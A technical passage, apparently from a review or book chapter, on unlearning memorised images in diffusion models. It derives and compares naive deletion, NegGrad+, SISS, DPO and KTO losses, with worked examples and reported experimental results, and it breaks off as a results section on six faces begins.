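Suppose that two colour faces of 256 by 256 pixels typically differ by 0.5 in each pixel value, on a scale from −1 to 1. With a standard noise schedule, the log-likelihood ratio between the two faces, averaged over noisy versions of one of them, is about 27,000 at timestep 250, 7 at timestep 900 and 1 at timestep 1,000. The two faces produce overlapping noisy inputs only in roughly the last hundred timesteps, where almost nothing of either face is left.

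At the other timesteps, training on retain images affects the forget image only through shared weights, and it can have the opposite of the intended effect. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) analyses this for unlearning in general. To a first approximation, a step of size $\eta$ down the retain loss changes the forget loss by

$$-\eta\;\nabla L_{X\setminus A}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_A(\theta)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on the retain set also improves the model's predictions on the forget image. This may have happened with the faces. After naive deletion, the similarity score (SSCD) was still 0.87, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) had fallen from 1.257 to 1.240, so the forget face had become slightly more probable.

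Naive deletion did better on the T-shirt. Its 300 steps with batches of 128 used 38,400 images, which in ordinary training would have included about 384 T-shirts, so leaving them out made a real difference. The model almost stopped generating T-shirts, whose share of its output fell from 0.74% to 0.04%. But it still assigned the T-shirt nearly the same probability as before, with the NLL rising only from 1.00 to 1.19, compared with 6.17 for the retrained model. This is probably because naive deletion corrected the network mainly at high noise, where T-shirts and digits share inputs and where every generation begins.

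### NegGrad+ and the choice of a weight

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, proposed a stronger baseline for classifiers called NegGrad+, which descends on the retain set while it ascends on the forget set. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) gives the objective with an explicit weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\beta\,L_{X\setminus A}(\theta) - (1-\beta)\,L_A(\theta)$$

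With $\beta = 1$ this is naive deletion, and with $\beta = 0$ it is gradient ascent. No formula gives the right value in between. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses a weight of 0.95, chosen by hand tuning.

A weight $\beta$ that balances the two losses at the first step is unlikely to keep them balanced. The forget gradient starts small and grows as ascent raises the loss, while the retain gradient is not expected to grow until the model is already getting worse on the images to keep. A fixed $\beta$ can therefore make the ascent too weak early in the run and too strong later.

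In *Deep Unlearning*, Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023) use a version of NegGrad+ that clips the ascent gradient to a length of 1 and measures accuracy on the forget set every 100 steps. Once accuracy falls below 10%, ascent stops and the remaining steps only restore performance on the retain set. This suits their task of making a classifier fail on a whole class. For a single image in a generator, the right stopping point is much harder to define, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of early stopping.

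The retain loss doesn't remove the instability of ascent. *Stable Forgetting* (2025), a study of language models, found that weights still grew excessively when training combined ascent with a retain loss, and attributed the growth mainly to the ascent term. Kurmanji and colleagues ran into oscillations with SCRUB, their method for training a copy of a classifier to disagree with the original on the forget set and agree with it on the retain set. To deal with this, they alternated between passes over the two sets and finished with extra passes over the retain set.

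Any weighting of the two losses also has limits. When the retain and forget gradients point in similar directions, ascent on the forget loss raises the retain loss too. *How Hard Can It Be?* shows that the dot product of these gradients determines the smallest drop in retain-set performance possible for a given amount of forgetting. *AEGIS* (2026) reports such gradient conflicts in diffusion models during concept unlearning.

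On classifiers, NegGrad+ protected the retain set but forgot incompletely. Kurmanji and colleagues mislabelled 100 training images by swapping the labels of two classes, then asked each method to forget those images. The original network confused the two classes on 92 test images on average, compared with 79 after fine-tuning on the retain set, 69 after NegGrad+ and 18 for a retrained network. They also trained an attacker to guess from the loss whether an image had been in the training data, where 50% accuracy is chance. In a test that deleted part of a class, the attacker scored 65.3% against the original network, 66.7% after NegGrad+ and 54.0% against a retrained network, so by this measure NegGrad+ did not improve the deleted images' privacy.

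### Deriving SISS

SISS (Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores), the loss that Alberti and colleagues designed for diffusion models, has the same two terms as NegGrad+. But its derivation starts from naive deletion and introduces the ascent only in the last step.

Let the training set $X$ contain $n$ images and the forget set $A$ contain $k$ of them. The total loss on the retain images is the total over all images minus the total over the forget images. Dividing by $n-k$ turns these totals into averages:

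$$L_{X\setminus A}(\theta) = \frac{n}{n-k}\,L_X(\theta) - \frac{k}{n-k}\,L_A(\theta)$$

For example, suppose three retain images have losses of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, and the forget image has a loss of 0.04. The average of all four is 0.10. The formula gives $\tfrac{4}{3}(0.10) - \tfrac{1}{3}(0.04) = 0.12$, which is the average of the three retain losses. Despite the minus sign, this is still naive deletion, because the subtraction only cancels the forget image's contribution to the full-data loss.

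Computing the two terms separately takes two passes through the network, one on a noisy version of a training image $x$ and one on a noisy version of a forget image $a$. To save a pass, SISS uses a single noisy image $m$, drawn from a mixture of the two noise distributions:

$$q_\lambda(m\mid x,a) = (1-\lambda)\,q(m\mid x) + \lambda\,q(m\mid a)$$

In *Adaptive-lambda Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores in Machine Unlearning for DDPMs and VAEs*, Dini and Jafari (2025) compare this to tossing a coin. The program adds noise to the forget image with probability $\lambda$, and to $x$ otherwise.

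Drawing from the mixture would distort both averages, so SISS corrects them by importance sampling, a standard statistical method that weights each draw by how much more probable it is under the intended distribution than under the one actually used. The weights are

$$w_x = \frac{q(m\mid x)}{q_\lambda(m\mid x,a)}, \qquad w_a = \frac{q(m\mid a)}{q_\lambda(m\mid x,a)}$$

and the loss becomes

$$\ell_\lambda(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n}{n-k}\,w_x\left\lVert \frac{m-\gamma_t x}{\sigma_t} - \epsilon_\theta(m,t)\right\rVert^2 - \frac{k}{n-k}\,w_a\left\lVert \frac{m-\gamma_t a}{\sigma_t} - \epsilon_\theta(m,t)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

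Both terms contain the same prediction $\epsilon_\theta(m,t)$, so the network runs only once. The target is the noise that would turn $x$ into $m$ in the first term, and the noise that would turn $a$ into $m$ in the second.

The single pixel from the earlier examples can illustrate this. Its value is 0.8 in the forget image and 0.88 after noise is added, $\gamma_t$ is 0.6, $\sigma_t$ is 0.8, and the network predicts noise of 0.3. Suppose the same pixel has the value 0.2 in the other image and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

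| | Other image | Forget image |
|---|---|---|
| Noise that would explain the value 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Squared error of the prediction | 0.4225 | 0.04 |
| Weight | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| Weighted squared error | 0.354 | 0.046 |

The value 0.88 is a little more plausible as a noisy version of the forget image, so that image gets the larger weight.

Up to this point, SISS has the same expected loss as naive deletion. To make the model forget faster, Alberti and colleagues multiply the forget term by $1+s$, where $s$ is a positive number that they call the superfactor. The 1 preserves the cancellation and the $s$ adds ascent, so the expected loss is

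$$\frac{n}{n-k}\,L_X(\theta) - (1+s)\,\frac{k}{n-k}\,L_A(\theta) = L_{X\setminus A}(\theta) - s\,\frac{k}{n-k}\,L_A(\theta)$$

This is the NegGrad+ objective, up to an overall scale, with $\beta = 1/(1+c)$ and $c = sk/(n-k)$. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that importance sampling in SISS mainly saves computation, and that the ascent term causes the forgetting.

For one face among 30,000, $k/(n-k)$ is about 1/30,000. If $s$ were 1, the ascent would have that fraction of the retain loss's weight and would do almost nothing in 60 steps.

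### What the mixture parameter does

In practice, $\lambda$ makes a great difference at the extremes, even though in theory the weights correct for any mixture. At $\lambda = 0$, every noisy image comes from $x$. The forget term then depends on rare draws that look more like noisy versions of the forget image, and these draws have enormous weights. With a log ratio of 27,000, no run will ever encounter one, so the forget term is almost always close to zero and SISS behaves like naive deletion. At $\lambda = 1$, the retain term vanishes in the same way, which leaves gradient ascent.

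In the face test, SSCD stayed at 0.87 with $\lambda = 0$. With $\lambda = 1$, it fell to 0.02, but FID rose to 327.8, a collapse almost as bad as that of plain ascent.

For values in between, the weights have upper limits:

$$0 \le w_x \le \frac{1}{1-\lambda}, \qquad 0 \le w_a \le \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the value Alberti and colleagues chose, the two weights always add up to 2, so neither can exceed 2 and no single draw can dominate a step.

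In the pixel example the weights were nearly equal, but a whole image has thousands of values, which together make it almost certain which image a noisy version came from. At most timesteps, one weight is therefore almost exactly 2 and the other almost exactly 0. A batch of 64 amounts to about 32 examples of descent on the training images and 32 of ascent on the forget image, and a single pass contributes to both terms only at the highest noise levels. By this reasoning, SISS saves computation in much the same way as halving the two batches would, and it makes the gradients noisier.

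Dini and Jafari argue that a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.5 can't suit every image or every stage of a run. They propose a small neural network that sets $\lambda$ at each step from the two losses and the lengths of their gradients. But the balance between forgetting and retaining depends on $s$, and for a given $s$ the expected loss is the same for every $\lambda$, so any improvement would have to come from less noisy gradients.

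### Holding the forget gradient at 10%

Alberti and colleagues adjust $s$ at each step to keep the forget gradient at about 10% of the length of the retain gradient. This lets them use one ratio for the whole run, even though the weight needed to maintain it changes.

The ratio also carries over between datasets much better than a fixed $s$ would. If the gradients of $L_A$ and $L_{X\setminus A}$ had equal length, the 10% rule would require an $s$ of about 3,000 for one face among 30,000, but only about 10 for T-shirts that make up 1% of the data. In the Stable Diffusion test, Leghettas and Püschel count an average of 66 retain images among the 128 generated for each prompt, so about 62 belong to the forget set, and $s$ would be about 0.1.

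*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) describes an unlearning method with a similar rule. It multiplies the forget loss by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, which makes them equally long before it applies fixed weights to the two losses. The method measures these gradients at the network's output, so it needs no extra backward passes. SISS controls the gradients with respect to the network's weights, which presumably requires a separate backward pass for each term. If so, sharing a noisy image halves only the forward passes, and each step saves less than half the computation.

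Ten per cent may be enough to make a model forget an image, because the forget gradient comes from that same image at every step and its effects probably accumulate. The retain gradients come from different images and partly cancel.

### What the proofs cover

Alberti and colleagues describe SISS as the first data-unlearning method with theoretical guarantees. They prove two things, and both are about the retain loss.

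Without the boost ($s = 0$), the gradient of SISS has the same expected value as the gradient of naive deletion for every $\lambda$. The mixture and the weights therefore introduce no bias, but unboosted SISS also has no advantage over naive deletion in the average direction of its steps. The equality does not hold for the boosted loss, which all the experiments use.

The second result concerns the boosted steps. Let $f$ be the retain loss, and let $v$ be an extra vector added to its gradient, with a length of at most $p$ times that of the gradient. If the gradient of $f$ changes at a rate of at most $K$ as the weights move, then a step of size $\eta$ from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta(\nabla f(\theta) + v)$ satisfies

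$$f(\theta') \le f(\theta) - \eta\left(1 - p - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta K(1+p)^2\right)\lVert\nabla f(\theta)\rVert^2$$

With $p = 0.1$, the bracket equals $0.9 - 0.605\,\eta K$, which is positive when $\eta K$ is below about 1.49. For very small steps, the ascent can cancel at most a tenth of the progress on the retain loss, even if it points in the worst direction.

This result assumes plain gradient descent and the exact gradient over the whole retain set, but Alberti and colleagues used Adam and computed each step from a batch. Using batches could matter a lot, because in a model that has finished training, the gradient over the whole retain set should be close to zero, while the gradient of any one batch is still sizeable. An ascent gradient 10% as long as the batch gradient might be longer than the exact gradient, in which case the proof no longer applies. The evidence that SISS preserves quality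 is therefore mainly experimental.

Neither result shows that the model forgets, as Alberti and colleagues acknowledge.

### Results on faces, small photographs and T-shirts

Alberti and colleagues also tested a version of SISS without importance sampling. This version computes the two terms in separate passes and takes twice the computation and memory. The table gives their results and those of Shi and colleagues, who tested the standard version with $\lambda = 0.5$.

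| Test and measure | Experimenters | Before | Naive deletion | SISS | SISS without importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, SSCD | Alberti and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| CelebA-HQ, FID | Alberti and colleagues | 30.3 | 19.6 | 25.1 | 20.1 |
| CelebA-HQ, SSCD | Shi and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.50 | not tested |
| CelebA-HQ, FID | Shi and colleagues | 17.99 | 22.20 | 22.02 | not tested |
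| CIFAR-10, SSCD | Shi and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.45 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, FID | Shi and colleagues | 5.27 | 8.77 | 9.05 | not tested |
| T-shirts in samples | Alberti and colleagues | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits, Inception Score | Alberti and colleagues | 9.6 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| T-shirts in samples | Shi and colleagues | 0.83% | 0.36% | 0.05% | not tested |
| Digits, Inception Score | Shi and colleagues | 9.67 | 9.52 | 9.37 | not tested |

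SISS forgot more than naive deletion in every test, without the collapse that gradient ascent causes. On faces, it reduced SSCD from 0.87 to 0.36 in 60 steps. It also improved FID from the original model's 30.3 to 25.1, but naive deletion reached 19.6 in the same number of steps, so the ascent in SISS made FID about 5.5 points worse than deletion alone.

The version without importance sampling forgot slightly more and had an FID of 20.1, close to that of naive deletion. Sharing noisy images may make the gradients noisier, which would explain the difference, but with only six faces it could be chance. The two versions did equally well in the T-shirt test. A developer with enough compute for the second pass has little reason to use the mixture.

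Shi and colleagues found weaker forgetting on faces. In 40 steps, SISS reached an average SSCD of 0.50 across ten faces, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Some faces therefore stayed above 0.5, the level that Leghettas and Püschel treat as significant copying. The shorter run probably explains at least part of the weaker forgetting. FID was about the same after SISS as after naive deletion, so in this test the ascent did not measurably reduce image quality.

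On CIFAR-10, SISS had little effect. SSCD fell from 0.54 to 0.45, and the NLL of the forget images barely changed, from 3.22 to 3.21.

FID can miss damage to the pictures the model produces in place of the forget image. Park and Park show examples in which these replacements are visibly degraded after SISS.

In the T-shirt test, Alberti and colleagues found no T-shirts in 30,720 samples after 300 steps of SISS, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.01%. After 50 steps, Shi and colleagues still found T-shirts in 0.05% of samples, with a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points across ten runs, so a short run doesn't reliably remove them. The 300-step run raised the NLL of the T-shirt to 8.09, well above the retrained model's value.

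### Results on Stable Diffusion

On Stable Diffusion v1.4, SISS succeeded on nearly 90% of the 45 prompts, leaving no copies among the 16 final images and keeping the average CLIP-IQA at or above 0.35 throughout fine-tuning.

Both versions of SISS preserved quality as well as naive deletion did and succeeded on noticeably more prompts. They also worked better on the original prompts, although the fine-tuning had used only the edited ones. This suggests that SISS changes more than the model's response to one exact wording.

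However, the definition of success is lenient. A model that still produced a copy 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of generating 16 images without one. The quality threshold is also low. Leghettas and Püschel measured an average CLIP-IQA of 0.79 for the original model on its memorised prompts and describe images below 0.5 as visibly degraded. If the two groups' scores are comparable, a run could produce visibly degraded images and still count as a success.

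Setting $\lambda$ to 0 made training numerically unstable in this test, because the forget term was often so small that the 10% rule multiplied it by extremely large factors. Alberti and colleagues left this version out of the comparison, reasoning that without the scaling it would be the same as naive deletion.

SISS also needs both copies to forget and other pictures to keep, and some prompts don't supply both. *Finding DoRI* (2025) applied SISS with its default settings to 112 memorised images, one at a time, for 35 steps each. It could not assemble both sets for 9 of those images, so they stayed in the model.

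## Direct preference optimisation against training images

SISS restrains ascent by holding the forget gradient to a tenth of the length of the retain gradient. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead pairs the forget image with a retain image and shrinks the gradients from both as the model's losses on the two images move apart. DPO was originally developed to train language models to give the answers that people prefer.

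### From human choices to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out to simplify reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that procedure, people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that scores answers, to these choices, and train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a person choosing answer $y_w$ over answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

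$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.

A language model trained on the score alone could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the model, the reference model. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best compromise between score and penalty has an exact formula:

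$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that scores 2 points more than another becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to it as it was before. The number $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is hopeless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues got rid of it by solving the formula for the score:

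$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

Two answers to the same prompt have the same $Z$, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss with no reward model in it:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

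In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on summaries and dialogue and was much simpler to run.

### From probabilities to denoising losses

DPO needs the probability the model assigns to an example. A language model can compute this exactly by multiplying the probabilities of successive words. A diffusion model reaches an image through a chain of denoising steps, and many different chains end in the same image, so the exact probability requires a sum over all of them. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the usual workaround, which is to apply the reward to the whole path from noise to image instead of the image alone.

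Wallace, Dang and colleagues published this version as Diffusion-DPO in 2024. Each denoising step draws from a Gaussian distribution, whose log-probability is a negative squared distance plus a constant. The constants are the same for the model and the reference model, so they cancel in the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which leaves a difference between two squared errors. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) give the rest of the derivation in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*. Noisy versions of the given image replace the paths that the model itself would generate, and an inequality moves the average over timesteps outside the logarithm, so training can use one random timestep at a time.

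What remains of the log-probability ratio is the implicit reward. Park and Park define it for an image $x$ as the amount by which the denoising loss has fallen since the start of fine-tuning:

$$r_\theta(x) = L(\theta_{\text{ref}}; x) - L(\theta; x)$$

The implicit reward starts at zero for every image because the two models are identical at first. If unlearning raises the squared error on the pixel from the earlier examples from 0.04 to 0.25, the implicit reward for that pixel becomes −0.21.

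The implicit reward is a good substitute for the log-probability ratio only if the denoising loss tracks what the model generates. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, show that this can fail in models retrained to generate a picture in two to eight steps. In an ordinary diffusion model, the error in the noise and the error in the image are proportional, as in the one-pixel example. Some few-step models compute their output with a different formula, which breaks the proportionality. Standard DPO was much less effective at removing people's likenesses and nudity from few-step models. Patel and colleagues had more success with a reward based on how well the model's image predictions agree at neighbouring timesteps.

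Flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3 are less of a problem. They predict a velocity, the direction from image to noise, instead of the noise. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives a DPO loss for them with the same structure, replacing the error in the noise with the error in the velocity.

### The loss for unlearning

For unlearning, the retain image $x_r$ takes the place of the preferred answer and the forget image $x_f$ that of the rejected one. Park and Park write the loss as

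$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r,\,x_f}\left[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(r_\theta(x_r) - r_\theta(x_f)\big)\Big)\right]$$

The developer always labels the retain image as preferred, without anyone comparing the two images. The constant $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ that weights the two terms of NegGrad+.

In the stochastic version, one step goes as follows:

1. Take the forget image and a retain image.
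2. Draw a timestep and random noise, and mix noise into both images.
3. Run the current model and the reference model on both noisy images, and compute the four squared errors.
4. Subtract the current model's error from the reference model's error on each image. This gives the two implicit rewards, and the difference between them is the gap $g = r_\theta(x_r) - r_\theta(x_f)$.
5. Compute $-\log\sigma(\beta g)$ and move the current model's weights down its gradient. The reference model stays as it was.

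Each pair therefore takes four forward passes, whereas SISS needs one for each noisy image. The two passes through the reference model add less computation than their number suggests, because they need no gradients. In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed a large-batch step of Diffusion-DPO at 183 seconds, compared with 162 for a related method without a reference model.

With a text-to-image model, both images should be paired with the same prompt, because $Z$ depends on the prompt and would otherwise not cancel. The standard Stable Diffusion test meets this condition. The choice of retain image is a bigger issue, which the next section covers along with NPO, a variant that uses no retain image.

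### Descent and ascent under one weight

The reference model's losses do not depend on $\theta$, so they vanish from the gradient. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the chain rule gives, for one pair,

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta L(\theta; x_r) - \nabla_\theta L(\theta; x_f)\Big]$$

A step down this gradient combines ordinary training on the retain image with gradient ascent on the forget image. Both have the same weight, $\sigma(-\beta g) = 1/(1+e^{\beta g})$, which shrinks as the gap $g$ widens. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5.

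Plain ascent has a weight of 1 throughout. The table shows the effect of replacing this with DPO's weight in the earlier single-pixel run, keeping the same step size and assuming that the retain loss stays constant.

| Steps | Size of error, plain ascent | Size of error, DPO | DPO's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 3.49 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 60.9 | 1.48 | 0.10 |

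Under DPO, the squared error is about 2.2 after 60 steps, and another 540 steps would only raise it to about 6.4.

Without the weight, the bracketed expression is the gradient of NegGrad+ with equal weights on its two terms. Rafailov and colleagues found that the equivalent for language models could make them degenerate, so the method relies heavily on the fading weight to prevent this.

But the weight never reaches zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an image that is always preferred to another must have an infinitely higher score, and in unlearning the retain image is always preferred to the forget image. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite gap in scores. DPO slows down at a point that depends on $\beta$, and the loss on the forget image at that point may be far from a retrained model's. DPO can still over-forget, though much more slowly than plain ascent.

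The Adam optimiser can also weaken this slowing effect, because its rescaling of the gradients partly cancels a gradual decline in the weight. With its usual settings, Adam divides by a running average that reaches back about a thousand steps. In a run of 60 steps, the large early gradients stay in that average, so the steps still shrink, but they would shrink much less in a run of many thousands.

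### A wider gap with a worse retain image

DPO's main weakness is that its loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Suppose $\beta = 1$, and fine-tuning raises the loss on the retain image by 1 and the loss on the forget image by 6. The rewards are then −1 and −6, a gap of 5. The DPO loss is close to its minimum, even though the model has become worse at the retain image.

| Change in retain loss | Change in forget loss | Gap | DPO loss | Weight |
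|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 0 | +2 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| −1 | +4 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| +1 | +6 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The last two rows have the same DPO loss, though one model improved on the retain image and the other got worse. The damaged model also has a much lower DPO loss than the model in the second row, which did some forgetting without harming the retain image. Because descent and ascent share a weight, the weight on the descent that could repair the retain image has also fallen to 0.007.

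Fu and colleagues worked out when a step does this kind of harm. To a first approximation, a step of size $\eta$ changes the retain loss by

$$-\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)\,\Big(\lVert\nabla L(\theta; x_r)\rVert^2 - \nabla L(\theta; x_r)\cdot\nabla L(\theta; x_f)\Big)$$

The retain loss rises if the dot product of the two gradients is larger than the squared length of the retain gradient. At an angle of 60 degrees, for example, this happens once the forget gradient is more than twice as long as the retain gradient. That is quite likely late in a run, because ascent lengthens the forget gradient. The shared weight scales both terms equally, so it can slow the damage but can't reverse it. The 10% rule in SISS prevents this increase to first order.

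The reference model does not prevent the damage because, although the original objective penalised every departure from it, the final loss compares the two models only on the images in the pair and uses only the difference between those two comparisons. Park, Yun and colleagues, who used DPO to remove nudity and violence from Stable Diffusion v1.4, found in preliminary experiments that its built-in regularisation did not preserve enough of the model. They added a separate penalty for any change in the model's prediction on pure noise, and left out lower noise levels so that the penalty would not preserve the content they wanted to remove.

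### How often this happens

Most of the measurements come from ordinary preference tuning, where developers want more attractive pictures and the dispreferred images are just less attractive. Fu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pairs of images that people had ranked, for 2,000 steps with batches of 2,048. The gap between the losses on preferred and dispreferred images widened as intended, but both losses rose. With longer training, scores from networks that predict human taste rose, then levelled off or fell, and the pictures became oversaturated and showed texture artefacts.

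Their remedy multiplies the dispreferred image's gradient by a factor small enough to satisfy the condition above, which they estimate from the network's outputs with little computation. On ImageReward, one of the taste-predicting scores, the original model got −0.05, Diffusion-DPO 0.17 and the safeguarded version 0.62. Plain fine-tuning on the preferred images, the counterpart of naive deletion, got 0.66, so the ascent half of DPO reduced the gain on this model. On the larger SDXL model, however, plain fine-tuning lowered the score and Diffusion-DPO raised it.

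Du, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Reg-DPO*, saw a worse version in a video generator with 14 billion parameters. The errors on preferred and dispreferred videos both rose sharply while the DPO loss and the shared weight dropped sharply. The videos kept deteriorating even though the loss curve alone would have suggested rapid success, and some runs ended in a grid-like blur. Du and colleagues argue that without a constraint on either error, both are more likely to grow than to shrink, especially when the output has many dimensions.

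Adding a separate loss on the preferred videos, which continues to act after the shared weight has faded, fixed this. Once the added loss was weighted about as heavily as the DPO loss, quality stopped declining and began to improve. On a set of human-activity videos, raters judged the visual quality better than plain DPO's in 262 cases and worse in 129, with 104 ties. For unlearning, the corresponding change would be to add some naive deletion to the DPO loss, which is easy because the retain images are already in the batch.

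*DenseDPO* (2025) reports that when two pictures are nearly alike but one has artefacts in some places, the loss on that picture tends to be higher than on the clean one, even in the places without artefacts. DPO raises the loss on the damaged picture, so it also makes the model worse at that picture's undamaged regions.

The problem also occurs outside image generation. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency in language models to drive the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer towards zero. *PrefPI* (2026), which applies Diffusion-DPO to generated trajectories, warns that a model can improve the objective by getting worse at the dispreferred samples instead of better at the preferred ones. When the contribution of the dispreferred term was capped and increases beyond the cap were penalised, training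 became substantially more stable. The cap is similar to the one Golatkar and colleagues placed on the forget loss for classifiers in 2019.

It is less certain how far this applies to unlearning. Raising the loss on the dispreferred image is the purpose of unlearning, not a side effect as in preference tuning. Unlearning runs are also much shorter, and their retain images are often real training photographs, on which the model already does well. A developer should still watch the retain loss itself during the run, because neither the gap nor the DPO loss shows whether it is rising.

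### KTO, which needs no pairs

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) gives every image its own weight. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) adapted KTO to diffusion models in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, so that the models could learn from images labelled individually as liked or disliked. They trained on 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images without pairing them.

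Park and Park's version for unlearning has one term for each set:

$$L_{\text{KTO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\Big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta r_\theta(x_r) - z\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\Big[1 - \sigma\big(z - \beta r_\theta(x_f)\big)\Big]$$

$\lambda$ sets the importance of forgetting, and $z$ is the reference point. The first term falls as the reward on retain images rises above $z$, and the second falls as the reward on forget images drops below $z$. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues estimate $z$ from the average reward on a batch of unrelated examples and never let it go below zero.

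The gradient again combines descent on retain images with ascent on forget images, but each image's weight is now the slope of the sigmoid, $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is the distance of that image's own scaled reward from the reference point. The weight is 0.25 at the reference point, 0.10 at a distance of 2 and 0.007 at a distance of 5.

In the earlier example, the retain loss is up by 1 and the forget loss by 6, with $\beta = \lambda = 1$ and $z = 0$. DPO gives both images a weight of 0.007. KTO gives the forget image 0.0025 and the retain image 0.197, about 80 times as much. KTO has therefore practically stopped ascent on the forget image but continues to repair the retain image.

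KTO has its own weakness, because the sigmoid flattens out in both directions. A retain image whose loss has risen by 6 also gets a weight of 0.0025, so KTO does almost nothing to repair the images it has damaged most. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues also tried $\log\sigma$ in place of $\sigma$, which would give such an image a weight of nearly 1. The plain sigmoid worked best in their preference tuning, but $\log\sigma$ might suit unlearning better, since a developer wants to repair badly damaged retain images.

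### Choosing β and stopping too early

In DPO, $\beta$ sets both the strength of the first steps and the gap at which they fade. The full multiplier on the two gradients is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)$:

| Gap | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.38 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.12 | 0.00000002 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.007 | practically 0 |

A large $\beta$ makes a run start with very large updates and stop almost at once. With a small $\beta$, the updates barely shrink as training proceeds, and DPO behaves much like NegGrad+ with equal weights and a lower learning rate. Li, Xu and colleagues criticise this coupling because developers cannot tune the step size and the stopping point independently.

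The right order of magnitude for $\beta$ also depends on how the program computes the loss. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so a program that sums the squared errors over them gets a gap 196,608 times as large as one that averages them. A $\beta$ copied from other code can therefore be wrong by that factor. In preference tuning, the effective constant is often about 2,500, at which the weight falls to 0.12 when the gap is only 0.0008. To keep training stable when the weight changes this steeply, developers use gradient clipping and learning rates of around 0.00000001. Park and Park's learning rate for faces was 500 times as high.

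Li, Xu and colleagues use the term "pseudo-convergence" for what happens when the gradient fades early. The model separates the two images by only a small margin, and training appears to have finished before the pictures have improved much. In unlearning, the same effect would leave a model that denoises the forget image slightly worse than before but still reproduces it. A flat loss curve is therefore not evidence of forgetting, and a developer has to generate images to check whether the model has forgotten.

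Linear-DPO takes $\beta$ out of the multiplier and replaces the sigmoid with a linear function that has a small minimum, 0.01 in the best setting. It also updates the reference model slowly towards the current model instead of keeping it frozen. On one set of prompts, this raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward score to 0.81, from 0.31 with Diffusion-DPO. However, it looks like a poor choice for unlearning. The minimum on the shared weight means that ascent on the forget image never fades away, and the moving reference removes the fixed point from which DPO measures how far the model has moved. Du and colleagues' additional loss on the preferred examples is safer because it keeps only the descent going.

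### Results on six faces

Park and Park compared these methods on the six CelebA-HQ faces that Alberti and colleagues had chosen. They report FID, SSCD and an aesthetic score, which is a network's prediction of how attractive people would find a picture. They apply the aesthetic score to the picture the model produces when given a noisy version of the forgotten face to restore. The table gives their results for the unmodified methods, with SSCD and the aesthetic score measured from timestep 250. A later section covers the versions they restricted to certain noise levels and image details.

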